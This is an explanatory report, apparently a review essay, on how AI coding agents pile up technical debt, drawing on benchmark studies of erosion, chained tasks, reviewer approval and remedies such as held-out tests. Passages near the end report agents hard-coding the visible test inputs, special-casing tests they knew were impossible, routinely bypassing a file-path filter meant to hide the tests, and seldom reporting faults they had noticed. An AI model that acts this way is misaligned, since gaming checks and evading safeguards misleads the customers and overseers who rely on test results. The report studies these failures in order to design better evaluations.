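GPT-6 Astra's better run solved 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. Its code was less verbose than the average human project, but its erosion was still well above the human average. For both models with two runs in the table, the higher-effort run produced cleaner code. Opus 5.5's higher-effort run cost about four times as much as its other run and solved three fewer checkpoints. The runs used different versions of the agent software, so differences this small may not mean anything.

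### Asking for better code

Orlanski's team tested whether asking for cleaner code helps. They gave three GPT models a prompt that told them to avoid oversized functions, long chains of "if" statements and other common faults. Average erosion was 34% to 58% lower than with the plain prompt, and verbosity was 28% to 36% lower. The code started out cleaner but then deteriorated at about the same rate as with the plain prompt, except GPT-5.4's, which became cleaner over time. The share of checkpoints solved fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about five checkpoints, which may be chance. There was no sign that the prompt made the code more correct.

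Chapados and colleagues stopped the deterioration with repeated measurements. Each time an agent changed its code, their software measured the functions it had just edited, listed any with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. They compared this with a general reminder about good design, sent just as often but without measurements. Average erosion at the end ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 with the reminder, depending on the model, but stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint with the measurements. An agent that sees a specific fault while working on the code will usually fix it, even if a general instruction at the start has little lasting effect.

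But a low erosion score can be misleading. Splitting function B into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion from 0.64 to zero, although the program would still make the same 11 decisions. To see how much of the improvement came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained.

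But splitting a long function is often what a good programmer would do. When the researchers read 20 of the largest reductions from two of the models, 17 had divided the code into named, separately testable parts. The total number of branches in the three models' SlopCodeBench programs also fell by 14% to 21%, which splitting alone cannot explain.

Asking for better tests did not have the same effect. In another version of the experiment, the software showed agents which of their new lines the tests hadn't run, but didn't mention complexity. Erosion rose slightly for three of the four models. A gate that requires thorough tests may therefore not improve the design, and could make it slightly worse.

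### Changes to existing projects

SlopCodeBench starts agents with an empty folder, whereas most professional programmers work on code that other people have organised. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-STEPS, a dataset of 168 chains of three to 11 pull requests taken from the histories of six established Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before adding it to the code. An agent can attempt each change on a clean copy of the human code, or work through the chain on top of its own earlier changes.

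On a subset of 80 pull requests from SWE-STEPS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 (66%) from clean copies but only 35 (44%) in chains. *EvoClaw* reports a similar pattern for 12 models, which scored over 80% on isolated tasks and at most 38% on continuous work. The failures in SWE-STEPS suggest that technical debt may not be the only cause of the drop. An AI model classified 20 of Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in chains as cases where it had confused the current task with an earlier one. In one case, it saw old test results for a feature it had already built and started building that feature again. Completing all 20 would have raised its total to 55, two more than from clean copies. Confusion could therefore account for the entire gap, although some of those 20 changes might have failed anyway.

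SWE-STEPS gives more direct evidence of debt because Shastry and colleagues measured the code itself, using SonarQube, a program that scans code for complexity and known maintenance problems. On a project called Haystack, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests in the chained setting, but SonarQube's estimate of the debt jumped near the end, while the estimate for the human developers' version stayed close to zero. On another project, Moto, Gemini's changes made the code steadily more complex, whereas the human changes often made it simpler. These comparisons cover only the longer chains in three of the six projects, so they show that an agent can pass every test while the code deteriorates, but not how often this happens.

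Another reason a low success rate on a long chain of steps is weak evidence of debt is that the risk of failure compounds with each step. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents took 69 programs through five to 15 demanding steps each, and an attempt counted only if every step passed. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 18.5% of tasks on average, and 38 of the 69 were never solved by any model. The average task has about eight steps, and an agent with an 81% chance of passing each one would finish 18.5% of the time even if its earlier code never got in its way. To detect debt, researchers have to show that later steps go worse than they would have from a better starting point.

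### What reviewers notice

A human reviewer might notice a poor design that tests can't detect. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with people's and found them similar by conventional measures. Among more than 22,000 changed files, 11 changes added a complexity of 10 or more, six by people and five by agents. The gap is much smaller than on SlopCodeBench, perhaps because small changes to an organised project leave less room to go wrong.

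The agents repeated existing code more than people did. For 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the researchers used an AI model to represent each function as a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar jobs would have similar lists even if the wording differed. They then scored each pull request by the highest similarity between any of its new functions and the project's existing code. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Near-copies are risky because somebody may later fix a bug in the original and miss the copy.

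Reviewers did not seem to mind the duplicated code. An emotion classifier found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than in comments on people's. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so the debt builds up unnoticed. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The study didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplication, and the classifier was trained on general English rather than technical discussion. Reviewers can also reject a change politely, and they may have less reason to get angry with a program than with a colleague.

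METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three well-known Python projects to accept or reject 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each repair. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, so METR rescaled the approval rates to count 68% as 100%. Even after this adjustment in the AI's favor, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

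Some of the rejected repairs broke other code or failed to fix the problem, which are ordinary faults that the tests missed rather than technical debt. Most of the other rejections were about quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. METR found that Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers still rejected many of the additional passing repairs for quality alone. A project that relied on tests would have seen a clear improvement, even though its maintainers would have had almost as much to send back.

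The agents had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code. The models are also old now, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent results come from Senior SWE-Bench, which scores solutions both on tests alone and on tests plus a judgement of the design. In July 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 passed the tests on 46.5% of tasks and met both standards on 29.1%. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 56.8% of tasks but met both standards on only 15.9%. A customer who compared the two on test results alone would choose GPT-5.5, even though its code is more likely to need redoing.

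### Whether the metrics predict later costs

A high erosion score matters only if it predicts that later work will take more effort, and researchers have long doubted that such measures can. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) cites several studies in which size was the only code metric that usefully estimated future maintenance. In those studies, complexity scores predicted maintenance only because long functions also tend to be complex. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), a study of how to set targets for maintainability, also remarks that counting lines often works surprisingly well.

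SlopCodeBench's own data support the doubters. A program's erosion had a correlation of only 0.17 with the cost of the next checkpoint, and practically none (−0.02) with the agent's success there. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at 0.50 and −0.21. Squaring the correlations with cost shows that erosion accounts for about 3% of the variation and length for about 25%. Changing the complexity cutoff from 10 to 8 or 12 made little difference. Even the figure for length may overstate its effect, since programs get longer as the problems progress, and later checkpoints may cost more for other reasons.

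The feedback experiment gives stronger evidence, because Chapados and colleagues changed the erosion instead of observing it. They removed nearly all of it, and the agents did no better on the hidden tests. Most of their estimates for SlopCodeBench were slightly negative, and one analysis pointed to a small loss. They suggest that the benefits of simple code will appear only in much larger programs, and that many failures come from misread specifications, which a tidier design cannot prevent. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither has been tested. For now, there is little reason to think that erosion makes agents fail in programs of this size.

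Human maintainers may be affected differently than models. People have trouble following a function with 92 paths through it, but a model can read the whole function at once, and Chapados and colleagues ask whether human ideas of clean code should apply to AI readers. Yet people also tolerate a fair amount of erosion. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library whose maintainers took part in METR's study, has an erosion score of 0.41, above the human average. Its maintainers judge a change by whether they want to look after it, which depends on things no complexity score measures, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

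A high erosion score is best read as a sign of a possible contingent liability, in the Dagstuhl seminar's sense. The size of that liability may depend on whether people or agents make the later changes. To measure it, researchers would have to assign the same change to comparable developers or agents working on clean and messy versions of the same program, as they have begun to do in recent paired experiments.

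## Whether later stages surface the debt or inherit it

A fault that gets through one gate may be found at the next, or when somebody tries to build on it. If that happened reliably, hidden debt would mostly cause delay. Otherwise, later work builds on the fault and may even copy it. Researchers have recently begun to measure which happens by giving an agent the same task twice, starting once from human code and once from an agent's code.

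### The chance that a fault survives

A later stage reveals a fault only if it exercises the faulty part and somebody notices the wrong result and traces it to the right cause. Boeing's joint test ended before the engine burn, so it didn't exercise the wrong clock setting. With Horizon, people noticed the shortfalls at once, but the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters.

Suppose a later stage has a 50% chance of exercising a fault, people notice 80% of the resulting failures, and they trace half of those correctly. The chance of catching the fault, s, is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If each of k gates independently catches it with chance s, the fault survives them all with chance

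(1 − s)^k

For s = 0.2 and k = 5, this is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Bringing it below 5% would take 14 such gates.

Real gates are rarely independent. Suppose that 60% of faults lie where none of the gates looks, perhaps because they all run the same tests, and that each gate catches half of the other faults it receives. The first gate still catches 20% of all faults, but the later ones add much less:

| Gates passed | Faults left, independent gates | Faults left, shared blind spot |
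|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 65% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

With the blind spot, at least 60% of the faults remain however many gates there are. The number of faults found at each gate can also mislead a manager. Out of 100 faults, the first three independent gates would find 20, 16 and 13, while gates with the blind spot would find 20, 10 and 5. The faster drop would make the work seem to be getting clean sooner, although more faults remained.

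### Building on a flawed design

Construction is a good test because builders have to use the design. In *Inter-phase Feedbacks in Construction Projects*, Parvan, Rahmandad and Haghani studied 30 building projects at an American public university, with budgets from $0.5 million to $60 million. In each, the designers finished the construction documents before builders bid for the work. The researchers built a simulation with separate rework cycles for design and construction, fitted it to 15 of the projects, and checked its predictions against the other 15.

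In the fitted model, designers worked at close to the planned speed but got about 21% of their work wrong, compared with 7% for the builders. Designs therefore tended to reach the bidding stage on time but with much undiscovered rework.

Construction then sped up the discovery of these errors. If C is the completed share of the building work, the average time to find a design error is its initial value multiplied by

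1/(1 + C)^1.188

An error that would take ten months to find before construction starts takes about 6.2 months when the building is half finished and 4.4 months near the end.

Until they were found, the design errors also slowed the builders and led them to make more mistakes. Undiscovered rework never exceeded 20% of the original design work in the simulations, and at that level builders worked about 21% more slowly. Together, the links between design and construction raised the average cost of a project by only 0.8% and its average duration by 5.8%. But they raised the standard deviation of total cost by 20%, so the harm from inherited errors was concentrated in a few projects.

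Parvan and colleagues inferred the errors in these projects from costs and dates, since nobody had counted them, and had to estimate 93 values from 15 projects. The faster discovery is their most certain estimate. The effect of design errors on builders' mistakes is much less certain, because values from almost zero to well above their estimate fit the records nearly as well.

A builder will almost certainly notice a beam and a duct that occupy the same space, but a programmer can miss a broken function because a new one can run correctly beside it.

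### Agents working on their own code

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a coding agent continues from its own earlier work. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once from code where the project's developers made the earlier changes and once from code where the agent made them. Everything else stays the same, including the hidden tests, and each attempt starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

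The researchers first replayed the developers' own changes in order. They kept a sequence only if every earlier test still passed, apart from a few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the cause is the agent's code rather than a contradiction in the benchmark.

The experiment ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, on two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 paired attempts at later tasks. In the table, "all tests" means that the new task's tests and all earlier tests pass at the end.

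| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests, from developers' code | All tests, from own code | Difference | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

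Agents did 5.6 percentage points worse on the new task when they started from their own code, and 14.0 points worse if the earlier tests also had to pass. The loss on the new task appeared in all ten combinations of system and model and ranged from 0.5 to 9.5 points. On the first change, where both attempts began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The loss also grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. No combination got more than 24% of its sequences through all three changes with every test passing.

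In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier changes before the new work began. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, the tests required names or interfaces that were missing or different. Some failures in that last group may be unfair to the agent, which could have written a working function under another name.

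Only 1.9% of the tasks that began with inherited failures ended with all tests passing. The agents could not see the failing tests and nobody had asked them to repair anything, so this figure is good evidence that old faults seldom surface by themselves during new work, but weak evidence about whether agents can fix failures they are shown. The 7.6-point loss on the new task is more informative because it excludes the old tests. The loss was still 4.4 points when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

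One of the projects, python_unidiff, reads files that list the differences between two versions of a text. An agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. Its version wrongly dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines. The next task was to make another part of the program accept strings too. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, copied the faulty method and failed.

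Much of this is not hidden debt in the strict sense, because the earlier change had failed its tests and a gate that ran them would have rejected it. On average, the agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks. SWE-Maintain let them continue after a failure, so it measures what happens after work passes a gate that is weaker than the hidden tests.

The deficit disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave for later agents is mainly failing tests, not code that is hard to maintain. For the 619 cleanest pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on all tests is −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any disadvantage is probably small. For the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a moderate disadvantage is still possible.

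The changes were also small. The developers' version typically altered 17 lines in one file, and the typical project had about 1,700 lines of Python. Three changes of that size can do little to erode a project's structure.

Code that passed its tests also sometimes caused failures in later tasks. In the parse_crontab project, an agent had to make old code work under Python 3, which lacks a function named "xrange". The developers defined the missing name once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the places that the task exercised, and passed the tests for that task and the next. But code that the developers added later also used "xrange", and eight of the ten tests for the third task failed. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since the developers wrote the later code with their own definition in place. Still, the agent had left part of the original job undone, and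 the first two sets of tests did not detect it.

### Inherited code that passed its tests

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that inherited agent code hindered later work even when it had passed its tests. The method, CodeThread, starts from existing benchmark tasks that involve changing functions in a real project. The researchers emptied the functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. The agent then attempted the original benchmark task on its rewritten code and, separately, on the human code.

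A rewrite was kept only if it passed all the project's existing tests and still failed all the tests for the follow-on task. The first condition rules out inherited test failures, and the second ensures that the agent hasn't already done part of the follow-on task.

Across four models and four benchmarks, success on the follow-on task was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations, the same in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. Some of these differences mean very little. On FeatBench, the comparison covered only 16 tasks shared by all the models, so a drop of 12.5 points equals two tasks.

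Pooling the results from every model's full set of tasks gives a steadier figure. Across about 2,560 pairs, the success rate was roughly five percentage points lower on agent code. The drop was about one point for GPT-5, nearly five for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and nearly nine for GLM 4.7. In 454 pairs, the agent succeeded on only one version. That was the human version 64% of the time, compared with about half expected if authorship made no difference.

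Changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors helped explain which version failed, while complexity and the other usual measures of maintainability did not. For example, a rewritten function might silently use a default value where the original stopped with an error. The existing tests did not cover the difference, so both versions passed. When the agent's rewrite changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

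Patel and colleagues asked an AI model to examine 262 failures on agent code where the rewrite differed meaningfully from the original. In 86% of them, the difference survived the follow-on task unchanged, so the second round of work rarely repaired the first. But the difference accounted for the failing test in only 21% of the failures, and the researchers could not explain most of the others.

### Reconciling the two results

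In both studies, conventional measures of code quality failed to predict problems, and faults from the first step usually remained after the second. Their findings differ on whether agent code that passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as human code.

| | SWE-Maintain, cleanest pairs | CodeThread |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the inherited code | Passes hidden tests for all earlier changes; new task not already solved | Passes existing tests; fails every test for the follow-on task |
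| Link between the tasks | 61% of all later tasks change a file that an earlier one changed | Follow-on task depends on the rewritten functions |
| Models | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Pairs | 619 | About 2,560 |
| Average difference on the later task | −1.1 points | About −5 points |

Part of the gap may come from how often the later task touches the inherited code. Suppose agent code lowers the score by five points when the next task changes the same file and has no effect otherwise. With 61% of SWE-Maintain tasks changing the same file, the average loss there would be about three points, which is within the interval for the new task alone. That loss does not fit the stricter measure, on which the agents did slightly better starting from their own code, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

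CodeThread's second filter also puts agent code at a disadvantage. It discards every rewrite that passed any of the follow-on tests, including those where the agent's first attempt happened to help with the second task. SWE-Maintain removed only tasks already completely solved. Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to succeed only from their own code when an earlier change had reached functions the next task needed. The filter sensibly keeps the two tasks separate, but it leaves an unusual sample. MiniMax M2.5's rewrites met both conditions on 754 of 1,377 tasks.

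CodeThread also used older models, and the loss varied so much between them that a different four could have given a much smaller average. Both studies may favour human code because it is public and the models may have seen it in training.

Researchers could settle most of this by running the same current models on CodeThread's tasks and comparing each rewritten function with the original on thousands of generated inputs. If the loss disappeared for rewrites that behaved identically, the debt would lie in behaviour the tests had missed. If it remained, the agents' code would be harder to build on even when it behaved the same. It would also help to split SWE-Maintain's clean pairs by whether the next task changes functions the agent wrote.

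### Longer sequences

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how individual failures propagate through a longer chain of tasks. They presented the same benchmark at a conference as EvoClaw, so the drop in EvoClaw scores from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38.03% at best in sequence is not an independent result.

The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages, and the average milestone changes about 27 files. When an agent submits a milestone, the software unlocks the ones that depend on it, whether or not the submitted code works.

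The score for each milestone combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes, F, with the working tests it breaks, B:

precision = (F + 1)/(F + B + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is twice their product divided by their sum. An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests and breaks 12 others has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 9/21 = 0.43 and a score of 0.56.

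Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score. Gemini 3 Pro fully completed the most milestones, but only 13.37% of them. The drop from isolated milestones to milestones done in sequence was largest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

As the sequences went on, cumulative recall kept rising fairly steadily, but precision levelled off. The agents could still write new features but were getting worse at keeping the old ones working.

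Deng and colleagues traced what they call error chains in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6. Each chain begins when a test that used to pass fails, and continues until the test passes again or the run ends. Later in the runs, failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the events. Chains that began with an ordinary mistake in the right part of the code accounted for about 57% of all events. Within that group, missing tests made up 17% of all events, and failures inherited through a dependency made up 12%. A fault that stops tests from running is especially harmful because it can hide other faults those tests would have caught.

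The agents' effort gave little early warning of accumulating errors. Through most of the first half of a sequence, they took fewer steps than on the same milestones in isolation, typically about 17% fewer, because they already knew the project. They did the extra work later, as they tried to deal with the errors that had accumulated.

None of the models in the study is current. The newest from Anthropic were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies have since released much stronger models, so 38% is no longer a fair estimate of what agents can do. The newer models that Pan and colleagues tested still did worse when they continued from their own code, which suggests that the problem persists.

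### How long faults last in real projects

Benchmarks stop after a few steps, but public repositories show what happens to code over months. Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 changes explicitly marked as coming from an AI coding tool, across 6,299 projects. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each change to see which problems it introduced, then looked at whether those problems remained in the latest version.

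Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. The share hardly depended on age:

| Time since the change | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed problems at a constant rate, almost none would remain in the oldest group. Problems from the last three months are perhaps six weeks old on average, so a survival rate of 21% over that time would leave fewer than one in a thousand after nine months. The flat pattern suggests that developers remove most problems early and leave the rest, the same pattern that gates with a shared blind spot would produce. But the groups come from different projects and periods, so this is an inference rather than a direct observation.

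How long a fault lasts varies widely. A maintainer of ArchiveBox took only hours to fix code that silently ignored errors. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, a reference to a nonexistent variable lasted 42 days, although it crashed the program whenever that code ran. In another project, a network request added in December 2024 still has no time limit. That fault will surface only when the other server doesn't answer, and the request may then wait indefinitely.

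Survival is a rough measure of debt. About 89% of the problems were code smells, such as unused variables, and many of them may never cause trouble. A problem can also disappear because somebody deleted or rewrote the file for another reason. When two researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the automatic survival label about 85% of the time. The study has no matching figure for human code, so it can't show whether problems introduced by AI tools last longer than those introduced by people.

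### Faults that everyone works around

A later stage can run into a fault, recover from it and still leave it in place. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session to learn how to work on a project. If developers move a folder and forget to update the file, the next agent gets a wrong direction. The paper treats this as documentation debt because correcting one line would fix the problem, while leaving it uncorrected burdens every session that uses the line.

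One experiment used three outdated instructions from real projects: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix 22 small bugs with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed. They fixed the bug nearly every time in all three cases.

The records of the agents' actions are less reassuring. In 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated test command, at least one attempt at testing found no tests to run. The agents had sent the output through a small program that shortens it, and the system reported that this program had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its repair tested nothing. It usually detected this and tried again, so it made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct command, an increase of a third. The researchers regard that estimate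 as exploratory and found no clear difference in effort for Haiku or for the other two instructions.

Agents acted on an outdated instruction in 133 runs and found the right place in 130 of them. Only 21 of their final reports mentioned the mismatch, none recommended correcting the file, and no agent corrected it. Sonnet mentioned the wrong test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the broken function, but in none of 20 when the bug report was vague. When the function was named, Sonnet usually encountered the bad command while checking its repair. When the bug report was vague, it encountered the command at the start, while looking for the bug, and had moved on by the time it wrote its final report.

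The agents had a good excuse, since their task was to fix a bug and nobody had mentioned the instructions. Most later tasks also don't mention existing faults, so noticing a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove it. If 50 sessions a month use the wrong test command and each wastes two calls, editing one line would prevent 100 wasted calls a month.

Outdated instructions did no measurable harm when the work didn't need them. None of the 84 runs with the outdated code location used it, because the agents had a quicker way to find the right file. This debt could still cause harm in tasks where agents have to rely on the instructions.

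### Whether late repairs cost more

Many arguments for strict early gates rest on the belief that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it remains. In software, this claim is usually associated with Barry Boehm, who studied the economics of programming from the 1970s onward. People often quote a hundredfold increase in cost between the first requirements and the finished product.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested whether issues take more effort to resolve in later phases, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found no consistent or substantial increase. They conclude that delay does not always make issues harder to resolve, though it sometimes may, and that money spent on earlier detection will not always be recouped.

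SWE-Maintain found a similar pattern for agents. When an agent passed all the tests from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on its own code. The effect of inherited faults appeared in how often the agent failed, which a comparison of successful repairs would miss. The construction projects also show that costs can vary widely even when the average is small, so a study of typical repairs may reveal little about the rare fault that much other work depends on.

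Repair effort also doesn't measure the damage done before the repair. Menzies and colleagues measured the work of resolving issues, but for Canada's public servants the main harm from Phoenix was the wrong pay they received while its faults went unfixed. Replacing the stub that charges $4 for every parcel may take an afternoon in either its first month or its second year, but by the second year the shop has undercharged for every heavy parcel it has sent.

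## Gates that expose debt, and what they cost

A check that sent a 6 kg parcel through the shop's order page would have exposed the $4 stub in its first month, but it would not have found the six copies of the delivery rule, because all six give the right charge. Every remedy misses some debt, and each uses money, time or expert attention that a project could have put into another remedy.

### Held-out and randomised tests

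Held-out tests are good at exposing hard-coding. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test inputs, so almost any other input would have exposed it.

Hiding all the tests deprives the agent of information about what the customer wants. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests for tasks from real projects, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the solvable tasks but still allowed special-casing. A reasonable compromise is to show some tests and hide the rest.

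Held-out tests also have to stay secret. In one of the experiments by Chapados and colleagues, agents routinely bypassed a filter that checked file paths for forbidden words. On the other two benchmarks, operating-system isolation blocked every attempt. Even a well-guarded test loses some of its value once the supplier learns why its work failed, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

Randomised tests avoid this by generating fresh inputs at every gate, but they need a way to check the answers. If the shop has no second program to calculate delivery charges, it can check a relation between charges instead, such as whether each extra kilogram adds $2. The stub fails because it adds nothing, and the faulty formula fails because it adds $4. A formula that charges $5 instead of $4 for the first kilogram would still pass if it added $2 for each extra one.

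### Rerunning every earlier test

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, only 1.9% of tasks that began with inherited test failures ended with all tests passing. A gate that reruns every earlier test would have rejected the failing code before the next task began. Agents had no clear disadvantage when their own earlier code passed these tests, which is a good argument for such a gate. But the code that passed may have come from easier projects, so forcing the rest to pass might help less than this result suggests.

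Rerunning every test at each stage takes more work as the project grows. If each of ten stages adds 100 tests, running only the new ones takes 1,000 test runs in total, while rerunning everything takes 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500. This is usually affordable for ordinary software, but it can be too expensive when the product is itself an AI agent, because every test has to run the model. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), and one called the cost of rerunning all the tests for every saved change prohibitive. Some teams ran a representative subset instead.

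Developers also have to update old tests whenever they change a program's behaviour on purpose. The gate would also miss faults such as the silent default values in the CodeThread rewrites.

### Whether test feedback teaches to the test

A gate can return failed work with an explanation of what went wrong. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such feedback helps over a long series of changes. Agents built a small web server that stores and returns records, then received up to 100 change requests. After each one, the benchmark tested the server against the whole current specification. A run ended when the agent failed a turn and had no retries left.

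Without feedback or retries, the best combination of model and agent software passed 6.2 turns on average. Detailed feedback and two retries per turn increased the number of turns passed by up to 12 times. GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns with its best software, but only 10.7 when it had the same number of retries and was told only that something had failed. Under the same change, Qwen3.5-122B fell from 39.4 turns to 2.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from the detailed feedback, not the retries.

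The large multiple partly reflects the scoring, which stops at the first failure that the agent can't repair. If all turns were equally hard, an average of 6.2 turns would mean the agent fails about one turn in seven, and an average of 57 would mean it fails about one in 80. Feedback would then have to fix roughly nine failures in ten. That is a big improvement, but it is more plausible than a twelvefold gain in ability.

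The same tests supplied both the feedback and the score, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain was real. In a typical message, the agent learned that the server had wrongly accepted an empty value in the "roast_level" field. The agent could correct its handling of empty values everywhere or add a check for that one field, and either repair would pass. Later requests added new fields with their own tests, which made narrow repairs less useful, but the agent could still patch each new field after the next failure.

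Researchers could settle this by reporting the results of only half the tests to the agent. Suppose the server passes 60% of each half at first and 95% of the reported half after feedback. If it also passes 90% of the unreported half, the agent has mostly learned what the specification requires. If the unreported half stays at 60%, the agent has only fixed the cases it was told about.

Some evidence suggests that feedback increases both pass rates and cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Agents can also cheat without feedback if they can read the tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) examined 55 cases in which Claude models special-cased an impossible test. In 16, the model had written the special case before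 running any tests.

### A thin end-to-end version

A thin end-to-end version does one real job from start to finish with no stand-ins. For the shop, a customer might order one parcel, pay with a real card and have the courier collect it. Running it exposes stubs, missing functions and faulty handovers. A longer end-to-end test would have revealed Starliner's clock error.

*SpecBench* provides indirect evidence for this remedy. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering results, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

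The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with over 25,000. Size predicted the gap only loosely, but larger programs have more ways for features to interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap and leave the customer with the same work to do.

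These tests ran on programs that were supposed to be complete. They show what a gate misses when it checks features separately, but not whether building a thin version early would have prevented the failures.

A thin version can be expensive to set up because it needs real services and equipment before most of the product exists. It also follows only one path, so it gives little evidence about unusual orders, heavy traffic or how hard the code will be to change. The shop should choose the parcel on the day of the test to make hard-coding more difficult.

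### The riskiest part first

Doing the riskiest part first exposes deferral. Suppose a project costs $4 million, including $1 million for a difficult function. There is a 30% chance that the function proves impossible, which would make the rest of the project worthless. A team that leaves the function until last spends $4 million either way. A team that starts with it spends $1 million and continues only if it works, so it spends $3.1 million on average (1 + 0.7 × 3).

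A team that starts with the difficult work may know less and have to redo some of it later. In this example, starting there is still cheaper on average unless the rework costs more than about $1.3 million, which is more than the cost of building the function a second time. If the chance of failure were only 5%, the limit would be about $160,000. The order therefore matters most when the difficult work has a substantial chance of failing.

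The main drawback is that the project looks bad at its early gates, as the payroll team's did when it began with the hard functions. Managers who reward reported progress will discourage teams from doing the hard work first, even though that order is better. The method also depends on knowing where the risk is, and reading a clock would probably not have ranked high on a list of Starliner's risks.

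### A required list of unfinished work

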